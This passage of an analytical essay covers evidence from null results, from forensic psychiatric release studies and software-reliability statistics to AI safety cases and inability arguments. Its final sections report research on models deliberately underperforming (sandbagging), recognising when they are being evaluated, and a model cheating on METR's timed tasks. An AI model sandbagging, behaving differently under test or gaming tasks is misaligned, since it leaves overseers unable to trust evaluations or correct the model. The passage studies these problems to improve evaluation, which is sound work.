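A second mass release followed a federal lawsuit in Pennsylvania. In *Dixon v. Attorney General of Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, seven patients sued on behalf of everyone at Farview State Hospital, and the court held that the commitments were unconstitutional. In 1971, 586 patients left this maximum-security hospital although nobody had officially declared them cured. Thornberry and Jacoby, in *The criminally insane*, traced them through hospital and police records and also interviewed them, which could reveal incidents that never reached the police. Their results challenged the assumption that people in such hospitals are extraordinarily violent. Because these results came from another state and involved different doctors, they make it less likely that the New York result was peculiar to New York's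 hospitals.

### Patients released in the ordinary way

Modern follow-up studies mostly track people whom a hospital, board or court chose to release, and their results tend to be encouraging. A 2016 review by Seena Fazel and collaborators found that patients released from secure psychiatric hospitals reoffend less than released prisoners do.

Low reoffending among released forensic patients, meaning those who come to hospital through the criminal courts, does not show that hospitals could release the rest just as safely. Prisoners generally leave when their sentences end, whether or not anyone thinks they are ready. Forensic patients often leave only after somebody has decided that they are ready, and many then live under supervision. Their low reoffending may mean that they were never very dangerous, that the doctors are good at choosing whom to release, or that the supervision works. We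 can't tell which from the figures alone. Reoffending would also be low if the doctors were still holding hundreds of harmless people.

Measured rates of violence also depend on how thoroughly researchers look for it. Interviews with the people who care for released patients reveal violence that official records miss. The MacArthur study followed 951 people after they left ordinary American psychiatric hospitals and found that 27.5% committed at least one violent act in an average of 41 weeks. The rate for the Baxstrom patients was only 14% over a much longer time, though few people would say that the MacArthur patients belonged in maximum security. The two groups differed, and the MacArthur researchers interviewed patients and their acquaintances instead of relying on records. People who behave in much the same way may therefore have a low rate of violence in police data and a high rate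 in interviews.

### Conditional release as a source of evidence

The Treatment Advocacy Center's *Treat or Repeat* (2023) discusses conditional release among the programmes for reducing reoffending. Conditional release also lets a hospital find out how a patient behaves outside. The hospital can begin with a day visit, then allow a night at home, and then try a supervised hostel. Each step restores something that custody removed, such as access to alcohol, money, contact with strangers or the chance to skip medication. If a step goes badly, the supervisors can bring the patient back before he has spent months unsupervised.

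Both Jones and James got something like this. In 1977, a few months after losing his second hearing, Jones received permission for daytime and overnight visits into the community. In March 2008 the Parole Board released James although he still hadn't taken the recommended courses. The plan was for him to live in a hostel and complete the anger course in the community, and the Board called its decision exceptional. If it had waited for him to finish the course in prison, it would have learned how he behaved on the course, but little more about how he behaved near a bar.

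Supervision may also make people less dangerous while it lasts. Paul Appelbaum's review of New York's outpatient commitment law, which lets courts order treatment in the community, reported that violent behaviour fell by 47% and arrests by 83%. These figures probably overstate the programme's effect, because people tend to enter it when they are doing especially badly, and some would have improved anyway.

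If supervision does work, good conduct under it leaves some doubt about what will happen when it ends. Recalls to hospital are ambiguous too. If a man stops taking his medication and his supervisor sends him back the same week, that may well be the right decision, but nobody will learn whether he would have hurt anyone, so the selective labels problem recurs on a smaller scale. Conditional release works best when trouble builds up slowly, as a relapse into psychosis often does, and offers much less protection against a sudden attack by someone who has kept every appointment.

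Still, it is the only one of these methods that produces evidence about this particular person in something like normal life. Oddly, a federal judge at an acquittee's first hearing can order only full release or commitment, so a judge who is unsure has no way to start collecting that evidence.

### What risk assessment adds

Structured risk assessment uses what happened to earlier patients to estimate the risk from a new one. An actuarial instrument does this with a formula that combines known risk factors. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* reports that thirty years before it was published, experts generally believed that psychiatrists and psychologists couldn't predict which patients would be violent. They now accept that a range of methods consistently do better than chance.

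Better than chance can still mean a lot of mistakes. Steadman's team found that two facts, age and criminal history, did most of the work in separating violent Baxstrom patients from the rest. They called a released patient high-risk if he was under 50 and scored at least 5 out of 15 on a scale of past offending:

| Group | Violent after release | Not violent | Share violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 with a score of 5 or more | 11 | 25 | 31% |
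| Everyone else | 3 | 59 | 5% |

The rule placed 11 of the 14 violent patients in the high-risk group. Holding everyone in that group would have prevented most of the violence, but it would also have confined 25 people who did nothing violent. Counting the 3 violent patients it missed, the rule made 28 mistakes in 98 predictions. Predicting that nobody would be violent would have produced only 14 mistakes, but it would not have helped anyone trying to prevent an attack. A count of mistakes is therefore a poor measure of a forecast unless it also takes into account how serious each mistake is.

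Researchers often measure a method's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen violent person as riskier than a randomly chosen non-violent one, counting ties as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The two-factor rule scores about 0.74, which is probably too high because the team chose the cut-offs after seeing which patients had been violent.

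Risk assessment formulas also face the selective labels problem, because their builders need to know what happened to people after release. If they have data only on patients whom doctors considered safe, the formula may do badly on the patients the doctors kept. A formula can also fail when the population changes. Steadman's next research group was 540 men charged with felonies and found unfit for trial, with an average age of 30. A rule based on whether someone is under 50 does little to distinguish between men in such a young group.

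## How much a test that finds no danger should change a belief

A null result comes from a test or a period of observation that could have revealed danger and didn't. Joshua Potenza's peaceful 19 months in jail were a null result, as are a security check that turns up nothing and a drug trial in which nobody falls ill. How reassuring a null result should be depends mainly on how likely the test or observation was to reveal the danger if it existed.

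### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. Someone commits it by concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought this form of argument was often reasonable.

Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, imagines that the FBI thoroughly investigates whether a man is a Soviet spy and finds no evidence that he is. The investigators can't be certain, but they can reasonably conclude that he isn't a spy, and reopen the question if new evidence turns up. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, describes historians reasoning in the same way about Roman military decorations. They have examined tombstones and accounts of campaigns and found no posthumous decorations, so they can provisionally conclude that the Romans didn't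 award them.

Both arguments assume that if the claim were true, we would know it. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, puts this more carefully: it must be reasonable to expect that reliable evidence would be available if the claim were true. People usually disagree about that premise. Some of Aristotle's works are lost, so we can't infer that he never discussed a subject just because the surviving works don't mention it.

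Walton also counted some precautions as arguments from ignorance. If Larry picks up a gun and doesn't know whether it is loaded, he should handle it as if it were. Hinton objects that Larry has no reason to believe the gun is loaded, since it would look the same to him either way. He is careful only because a mistake could kill someone.

Hinton is right to separate these. Holding Terry Foucha because no doctor would vouch for him might have been a defensible precaution, like Larry's, but the Louisiana judge went further and ruled that Foucha was dangerous.

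Walton's example of an airline pilot has the same structure as the cost formula for release decisions. The pilot has no evidence of further turbulence but tells the passengers to fasten their seat belts, because a needless announcement would barely inconvenience them and an unexpected jolt could injure them. Walton suggests that even if weighing the outcomes by their probabilities favoured saying nothing, a burden of proof favouring safety should tip the decision towards the announcement. The reason is unclear, since the calculation already includes the injuries. The extra caution makes sense only if the pilot doesn't trust his estimate of how likely turbulence is.

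Walton thought that when neither side has evidence, the burden of proof determines whether an argument from ignorance is reasonable. A customer says she left a dress at the dry cleaner's, but she has lost the receipt and the cleaner's books don't mention the dress. The judge can rule against her because she has to prove she left it. She couldn't win by arguing that the cleaner hadn't proved otherwise. According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton thought fallacious arguments from ignorance often reverse the burden of proof and leave the other side with one that is hard to meet. The English prisoners who had to show reduced risk but couldn't get onto the courses had such a burden.

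The philosopher Elliott Sober approached this problem using the law of likelihood, which holds that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the observation favours the first.

Sober's main example was the search for fossils intermediate between two living species. Suppose the chance of finding one is 1% if the species share an ancestor and 0.1% if they don't. Finding one then favours common ancestry by ten to one. Failing to find one has a probability of 99% under common ancestry and 99.9% under separate ancestry, so it favours separate ancestry by a factor of only about 1.01. The slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is therefore strictly false here, but a good approximation when a search had little chance of success.

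Walton asked when people may accept a conclusion for the time being, which depends partly on what they need it for and who has to prove what. Sober asked how far an observation favours one hypothesis over another, regardless of what anyone does about it. A weak search supports no conclusion under Walton's scheme, while Sober would count it as very weak evidence. For a release decision, it seems best to begin with Sober's ratio, because a judge needs to know how probable the danger is before deciding whether that probability is acceptable.

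### From a null result to a probability

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns Sober's ratio into a new probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that someone is dangerous divided by the probability that he is safe. A 10% probability of danger means odds of 1 to 9. Sensitivity is the probability that a test finds the danger when the danger is there, so a dangerous person passes with probability 1 − sensitivity. After a null result:

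odds of danger after = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (probability that a safe person passes)

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are dangerous, and a test finds half of them and raises no false alarms. Then 50 dangerous people and all 900 safe people pass. The probability that someone who passed is dangerous is 50/950, or 5.3%. If the test finds 90% of the dangerous people, only 10 of them pass, and the probability falls to 10/910, or 1.1%.

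The result also depends on the prior, the probability of danger before the test:

| Probability of danger before the test | After passing a test with 50% sensitivity | After passing a test with 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 25% | 6.3% |

If a court would hold anyone with more than a 9% chance of being dangerous, it would release someone who passes the weaker test if their chance was 10% beforehand, but not if it was 40%. People who agree about how good a test is can therefore still disagree about whether to release someone who passes it.

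The table assumes that every safe person passes. If the test flags some safe people, a pass is less informative. A coin toss, for example, flags half of the dangerous people and half of the safe ones, so the fraction in the formula is 0.5/0.5 and the odds don't change. Interpreting a pass therefore requires the test's false alarm rate as well as its sensitivity.

The formula also shows how little good behaviour in custody changes the odds. Suppose a dangerous man has an 80% chance of getting through a year in jail without violence, and a safe man 95%. A peaceful year then lowers a 40% probability of danger only to 36%. These figures are invented, but the change will be small whenever dangerous and safe people behave much alike in jail.

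A test's sensitivity is usually the hardest number to get. To measure it, testers need to try the test on subjects they already know to be dangerous and count how many it misses. A hospital's release records can't fully supply this data because of the selective labels problem. The FBI has a similar problem with Bob, since the spies it knows about are the ones who got caught.

### Taking a second test

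Suppose someone with a 10% probability of being dangerous passes a test with 50% sensitivity, which lowers the probability to 5.3%, and then passes a second test with the same sensitivity. Out of 1,000 such people, 50 who are dangerous pass the first test. If the second test's misses are independent of the first's, it catches half of those 50, leaving 25 dangerous people among the 925 who passed both, or 2.7%. But if both tests miss the same people, all 50 pass again and the probability stays at 5.3%.

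Two interviews by the same psychiatrist are likely to miss the same dangerous people, because a man who can charm the psychiatrist once can probably do it again. A search of police records is less likely than a second interview to miss the people the first one missed. A different method therefore often adds more evidence than a repeat of the first, even if it is no more accurate on its own.

Testers who don't know how good their test is should also learn less from repeating it. Suppose the sensitivity is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and that the misses are independent once the sensitivity is fixed. The average sensitivity is 50%, so one pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 5.3%, just as it would if the sensitivity were known to be 50%. After two passes the probability is 4.4%, compared with 2.7% for independent tests of known 50% sensitivity. After ten passes it is about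 1.9%, compared with about 0.01%. Later passes lower the probability less because, if the person is dangerous, each earlier pass makes it more likely that the test's sensitivity is only 10%.

### No failures in n trials

Some tests estimate a rate instead of classifying a subject as dangerous or safe. A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a death wants to know how likely a death is next time. The observed rate is zero, but a true rate of one in a thousand would probably also have produced no deaths in 300 operations.

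If the true probability of a failure is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual method is to find the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for series of more than 30 patients.

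They had a practical reason. Keyhole surgery was booming, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* describes surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of operations. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that puts low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest, but by the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

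The difference between zero and the upper bound matters most when many people will use the product. If a product has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, and more if they see even one.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which can't be calculated without a prior.

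The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A car that completes three million trips on dry roads may still crash on ice. Engineers call the mix of situations in real use the operational profile, and they try to sample their tests from it. This is feasible for a machine with a settled job, but much harder for a product whose uses are not yet known, such as a new AI model. It is also difficult when users look for weak points, because they can make a rare situation common.

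### A difference that isn't significant

Many safety studies compare two groups. Suppose 10% of people on an old drug have a serious side effect, and researchers want to know whether a new drug is worse. They give each drug to 100 people and run an ordinary significance test. They assume that the drugs are equally safe and reject that assumption only if it would make a difference as large as the observed one surprising. If the result isn't significant, they haven't shown that the new drug is worse. People often read this as showing that it is equally safe.

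But if the new drug raised the rate of side effects from 10% to 15%, a study of this size would have only about a 19% chance of a significant result. Statisticians call that chance the study's power, and it serves as the sensitivity in the Bayesian formula. If the drugs are equally safe, the result is non-significant 95% of the time. So someone who thought it 50% likely that the new drug was worse by that amount should lower that probability only to about 46% after a non-significant result.

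Researchers guard against the mistake by saying that a test "fails to reject the null hypothesis" (the assumption of no difference). *Presumptive Reasoning and the Pragmatics of Assent* (1998) compares this phrase to the standard warning against arguments from ignorance, and suggests that scientists do reason from presumptions here, although they commonly deny it. The comparison fits, because an ordinary significance test presumes no difference until someone shows otherwise. That is a sensible way to stop researchers from announcing false discoveries, but in a safety test the same presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm.

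Equivalence testing reverses that burden. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to tolerate, and assume the true difference is at least that large unless the data rule it out. When only harm matters, as in most safety studies, they use a one-sided version called a non-inferiority test. In practice, they calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, and check whether its harmful end is below the margin.

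Suppose the margin is five percentage points, and 12 of the 100 people in each group have the side effect. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points in the new drug's favour to 9 points against it. The new drug therefore fails the non-inferiority test, even though it did as well as the old one. With the same rates, the trial would need about 325 people in each group for the new drug to pass.

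Under the ordinary test, a small or careless study helps anyone who hopes to find no danger, because it is unlikely to find a significant difference. Under the non-inferiority test, such a study usually fails to show safety, so the people who want to market the drug have a reason to pay for a bigger one. But in either kind of study, careless measurement can make two unequal groups look alike.

Statistics can't settle how much extra harm is acceptable, so someone has to choose that margin. A company allowed to choose its margin after seeing the data could declare almost anything safe. Courts have a similar problem when a statute requires strong proof of danger without saying how likely the harm must be.

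The rule of three can be used in the same way. If people will tolerate at most one failure in 1,000, then 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, but 300 are not. But according to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), clinical reports commonly omit the confidence interval when no adverse events occurred, partly because the usual approximate methods don't work with a count of zero.

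### Why testing alone can't establish very high reliability

A common target in civil aviation is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The rule of three implies that showing a piece of flight software meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years, if nobody changed the software during that time.

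Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. They also examined two ways to avoid the long tests these methods require.

Reliability growth models estimate how reliable software has become from the record of bugs that testers have found and fixed. Butler and Finelli found that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing. That makes sense, because a record of frequent failures contains little information about rare ones.

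The other method is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 uses. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a trillion uses. But the teams may all mishandle the same difficult situation. If 1% of one version's failures occur in situations where the other two also fail, all three fail together once in a million uses, which is a million times as often.

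Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. To check that all three versions fail together only once in a trillion uses, engineers would have to run trillions of trials, and they adopted the three-version method to avoid tests of that size. Independence between tests of a person is easier to check when failures are common, because the tests will sometimes disagree and investigators can see which was right.

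Littlewood and Strigini (1993) were similarly pessimistic in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They point out that the most critical software usually comes without a rigorous demonstration that it meets its numerical target, and that such targets are often near or beyond the limits of what engineers can do.

If a Bayesian assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the software then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. A clean record therefore supports confidence about a period roughly as long as the test, but not about a much longer one.

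IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends tests based on probability for validating software at its most demanding safety level. However, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that another part of the standard describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate with such methods.

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, if they just follow a standard, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's conclusion if the required reliability is modest. A protection system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 uses needs only about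 3,000 trials without a failure.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers normally know something about software before they test it. They may have proved mathematically that parts of it are correct, or have years of experience with an earlier version. A Bayesian assessor can express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update it with the test results. But few people could honestly provide all those probabilities.

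In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the earlier evidence justifies, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some figure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that this partial statement can replace a full prior. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), this worst-case prior needn't represent what the assessor believes.

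Before any testing, even a confident claim that a system is reliable can leave a high chance of failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers how to treat an expert's claim about a system when the expert isn't certain of it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the other 1% of cases, the system might fail every time. The chance of a failure on the next use could therefore be about 1%, a thousand times the claimed rate. A few successful tests rule out a system that always fails, so testing quickly removes the worst possibilities.

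Removing the less extreme possibilities takes longer. Let q be the assessor's confidence before testing that the failure rate is no higher than a low value e, and let b be the highest acceptable rate. In the worst case consistent with this, the rate is either exactly e or just above b. After n independent tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is acceptable is at least:

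q(1 − e)ⁿ / [q(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose b is one in a million and e is one in ten million. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the rate is acceptable needs about 830,000 clean tests to become 95% confident. One who starts out 50% confident needs about 3.3 million, slightly more than the figure from the rule of three. The smaller number of tests therefore depends on strong earlier evidence, and an assessor who overrates that evidence will stop testing too early.

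These calculations assume independent tests, but successive runs of the same program may succeed or fail together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when the assessor can't rule this out. If the earlier evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate.

A simplified example shows how a long series of clean runs can favour the worse of two systems. Suppose the better system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run, independently of the others, so it has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure. The worse system has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing, but its runs either all succeed or all fail, so it has a 99.98% chance of the same clean record. Ten thousand clean runs therefore favour the worse system by 2.7 to 1. It is sensible to find out whether the runs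 depend on one another before relying on a long series of them.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against taking the worst case when no event has occurred. It holds that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to put all the available information into the prior. Priors meant to express ignorance can also give different results. After 300 clean trials, one common choice gives an expected failure rate of 0.33% and another gives half that.

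The same work warns that using an upper bound in a later decision may make that decision too cautious. Suppose a hospital has released 30 patients of a certain kind and none has become violent. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10%. If the hospital treats that bound as the next patient's probability of violence and holds anyone above 9%, it will hold him even though none of the 30 became violent. An assessor who started by treating every rate as equally likely would put the probability at about 3%. The cost formula already builds in caution, so a hospital that also inflates the probability counts that caution twice.

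## Arguing from evaluations that an AI system is too weak to do serious harm

Developers can't responsibly estimate the risk of the worst harms people fear from AI, such as an engineered epidemic, by releasing a model and counting how many follow. They have instead mostly tested whether the model is able to do the harmful thing at all. If it can't, it doesn't much matter who uses it or how it would behave unsupervised.

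An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe to release because it can't do the harm in question. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain it in *Safety Cases* by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. One answer is that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. That answer holds even if nobody guards the diamond, and it requires no knowledge of the infant's character.

A developer can present the argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that whoever judges a safety case should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and the default is not to release.

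In one illustration, the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths has to be below one in ten million per year. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. An inability argument avoids the wait because a system that can't cause such an event meets any target, but the developer then has to show that the system can't cause one.

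### The steps and their assumptions

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer first lists the ways the model could lead to harm, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then tests whether the model can help with at least the easiest attacks, assuming that if it can't, it probably can't help with harder ones.

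This step assumes that the list is complete enough, and that what is easy for people is also easy for models. The list may be incomplete because governments keep some methods of attack secret, and nobody can list attacks that don't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for new kinds of attack after release and take the model offline if necessary. They admit that the harm might happen before the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The ranking is also based on difficulty for people, which often differs from difficulty for language models in both directions.

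Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. To test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, evaluators might ask it questions about the subject. For cyberattacks, they can use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system.

This argument works only if any system able to do the harm could also do the proxy task used in the evaluation. If a system could do the harm another way, failing the proxy task is little evidence that it is too weak. The developer also needs to know what score would be worrying, and so has to find out how people with different levels of skill do on the same tasks. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly.

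*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments from indirect ones. In a direct argument, evaluators give the system a reason to manipulate people and a realistic setting in which to try, and it fails. In an indirect argument, they show that it lacks a capability needed for manipulation, such as strategic planning. Testing for that capability may well be cheaper, because a realistic test of manipulation needs human participants, but the conclusion holds only if manipulation requires the capability.

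The third step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to get the model to show the most it can do. They try different prompts, give it tools such as a web browser, and add scaffolding, software that lets it work through a task in many steps. They also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the task done well. This step depends on evaluators getting at least as much out of the model as an attacker could.

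Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why fine-tuning might fail to reveal an ability. The examples may be too few or too similar, or the training may go wrong. The model may be able to do the task in a way that the examples don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Goemans and colleagues add that a government could have better examples than the evaluators do, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities.

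If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it will be unable to cause the harm for as long as the release lasts. This assumes that nothing important will change in that time. A model that fails even much easier versions of the task leaves a wider margin of safety than one that almost succeeds, so small mistakes in the earlier steps of the argument matter less.

Clymer and colleagues break their version of the argument into five claims. A developer who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 59% sure that all five are true. If any claim is false, the tests no longer show that the model is too weak to do serious harm, although it may still be. Showing that a model *has* a dangerous ability is much simpler, because one convincing demonstration is enough.

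### Which assumptions developers can defend

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) asked which of these assumptions a developer could justify. They thought the answer depended on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model acting on its own.

For misuse, evaluators only have to do as well as the attackers. Experts may be able to list what attackers would try, and evaluators can have better access than the public, such as to a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart therefore thought that developers might be able to justify the assumptions behind this argument, though doing so would be harder if the attackers had the resources of a state.

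When a model acts on its own, no human attacker sets the standard, so evaluators have to find something close to the model's true limit. The model might notice a route to harm that no person has thought of, and that route might not require any of the skills the proxy tasks measure. Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify the assumptions in that case. They were no more hopeful about forecasts for future models, which assume that warning signs appear well before the danger. Nobody had a method for predicting whether there would be such a gap or how long it would last.

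They proposed that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications for outside experts to review, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. Taken literally, this would have stopped work on any system that might do serious harm on its own, because they thought the assumptions could not be justified for such systems. This is consistent, but it makes the list of assumptions more a reason to halt development than a guide to better testing.

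Since then, at least one developer has published such an argument and outsiders have reviewed it. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend). It reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human to do such harm, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked both.

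*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers found the safety case's argument unusually explicit, but disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases one bad change got past the ordinary checks, though nobody had hidden anything.

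The CrowdStrike case is a good objection, because a scheming model could presumably make a change that looks like an honest mistake. Knight Capital is a weaker example because it falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

They also judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. DeepMind hadn't made clear whether the "model" included the tools and memory that employees might give it, and hadn't ruled out that it was deliberately underperforming. So the procedure that Barnett and Thiergart wanted has now been carried out at least once, and it found the assumptions about autonomous harm still unjustified.

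### How often evaluators find a planted ability

Measuring a test's sensitivity requires subjects already known to be dangerous, and with AI, researchers can create them. They train a model to underperform deliberately, which the field calls sandbagging, and then ask other people to detect it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained small language models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers could use the password to confirm that a model had the ability, then try to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning on good examples worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred examples. When many of the examples were wrong, fine-tuning did not restore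 full performance, however many examples they used.

That last result matters for the most worrying abilities. If a model can do something no human expert can, nobody can write the good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues could often manage without them by rewarding the model for good answers, but this requires someone who can recognise a good answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested the evaluators as well as the methods. One team prepared five models. Two hid an ability by underperforming on certain tests, and three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead the evaluators. A second team had to work out which were which. After 160 hours of work, and without being allowed to train the models, it had classified one of the five correctly. It had flagged all three honest models and one of the two that hid an ability, and had cleared the other.

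When the team was allowed to train the models and given another 80 hours, it got two out of five right and caught the model it had missed earlier. Fine-tuning on one correct example restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

This result is more favorable to an inability argument than it looks from the score. A developer needs to know the most a model can do, not whether it was holding back, so it can use the score after training. Training on other tasks, where the models weren't holding back, didn't work, so evaluators need a correct example of the specific task they are worried about.

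The sample is also tiny. Two successes out of two are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a method that misses as many as 78% of such models. Both models came from the same base model, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate. The result could also understate or overstate how well the method would work on real cases. Planted cases may be harder to find than accidental ones, because a team was trying hard to fool the evaluators. But an ability that researchers have locked away artificially may be easier to recover than one that a model is hiding for reasons of its own. So nobody can have much confidence in the sensitivity they put into Bayes' theorem for a real evaluation.

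In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that existing models could deceive evaluators in this way. By the end of 2025, Taylor and colleagues were writing that leading models already had many of the abilities such deception requires.

### Tests that models recognise and scores that nobody can interpret

One of those abilities is recognising a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell records of tests from records of real use with an AUC of 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

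A model that recognises a test may still perform as well as it can, in which case the recognition doesn't weaken an inability argument. It is a more serious problem for arguments about how a model chooses to behave, just as a patient's good conduct on a supervised ward is weak evidence about his conduct at home. Unlike the hospital, however, evaluators can retrain a copy of the model and test it again.

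A measurement can also become unreliable when a model does too well. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated.

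Neither way of scoring cheating attempts is obviously right. Counting them as successes may credit the model with work it can't do, while counting them as failures may overlook work it could have done honestly. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, this model would be far below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and far above it if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust, which seems right, because the test no longer measures what it was supposed to.

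### A null result in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete five tasks. Together the tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, so the trial was about as close to the real worry as a safe test can get. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

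The main outcome was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) did, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

The trial had little chance of finding one, though. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. Learning only that the result wasn't significant should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts, which slightly favour the internet group, would lower it to about 30%.

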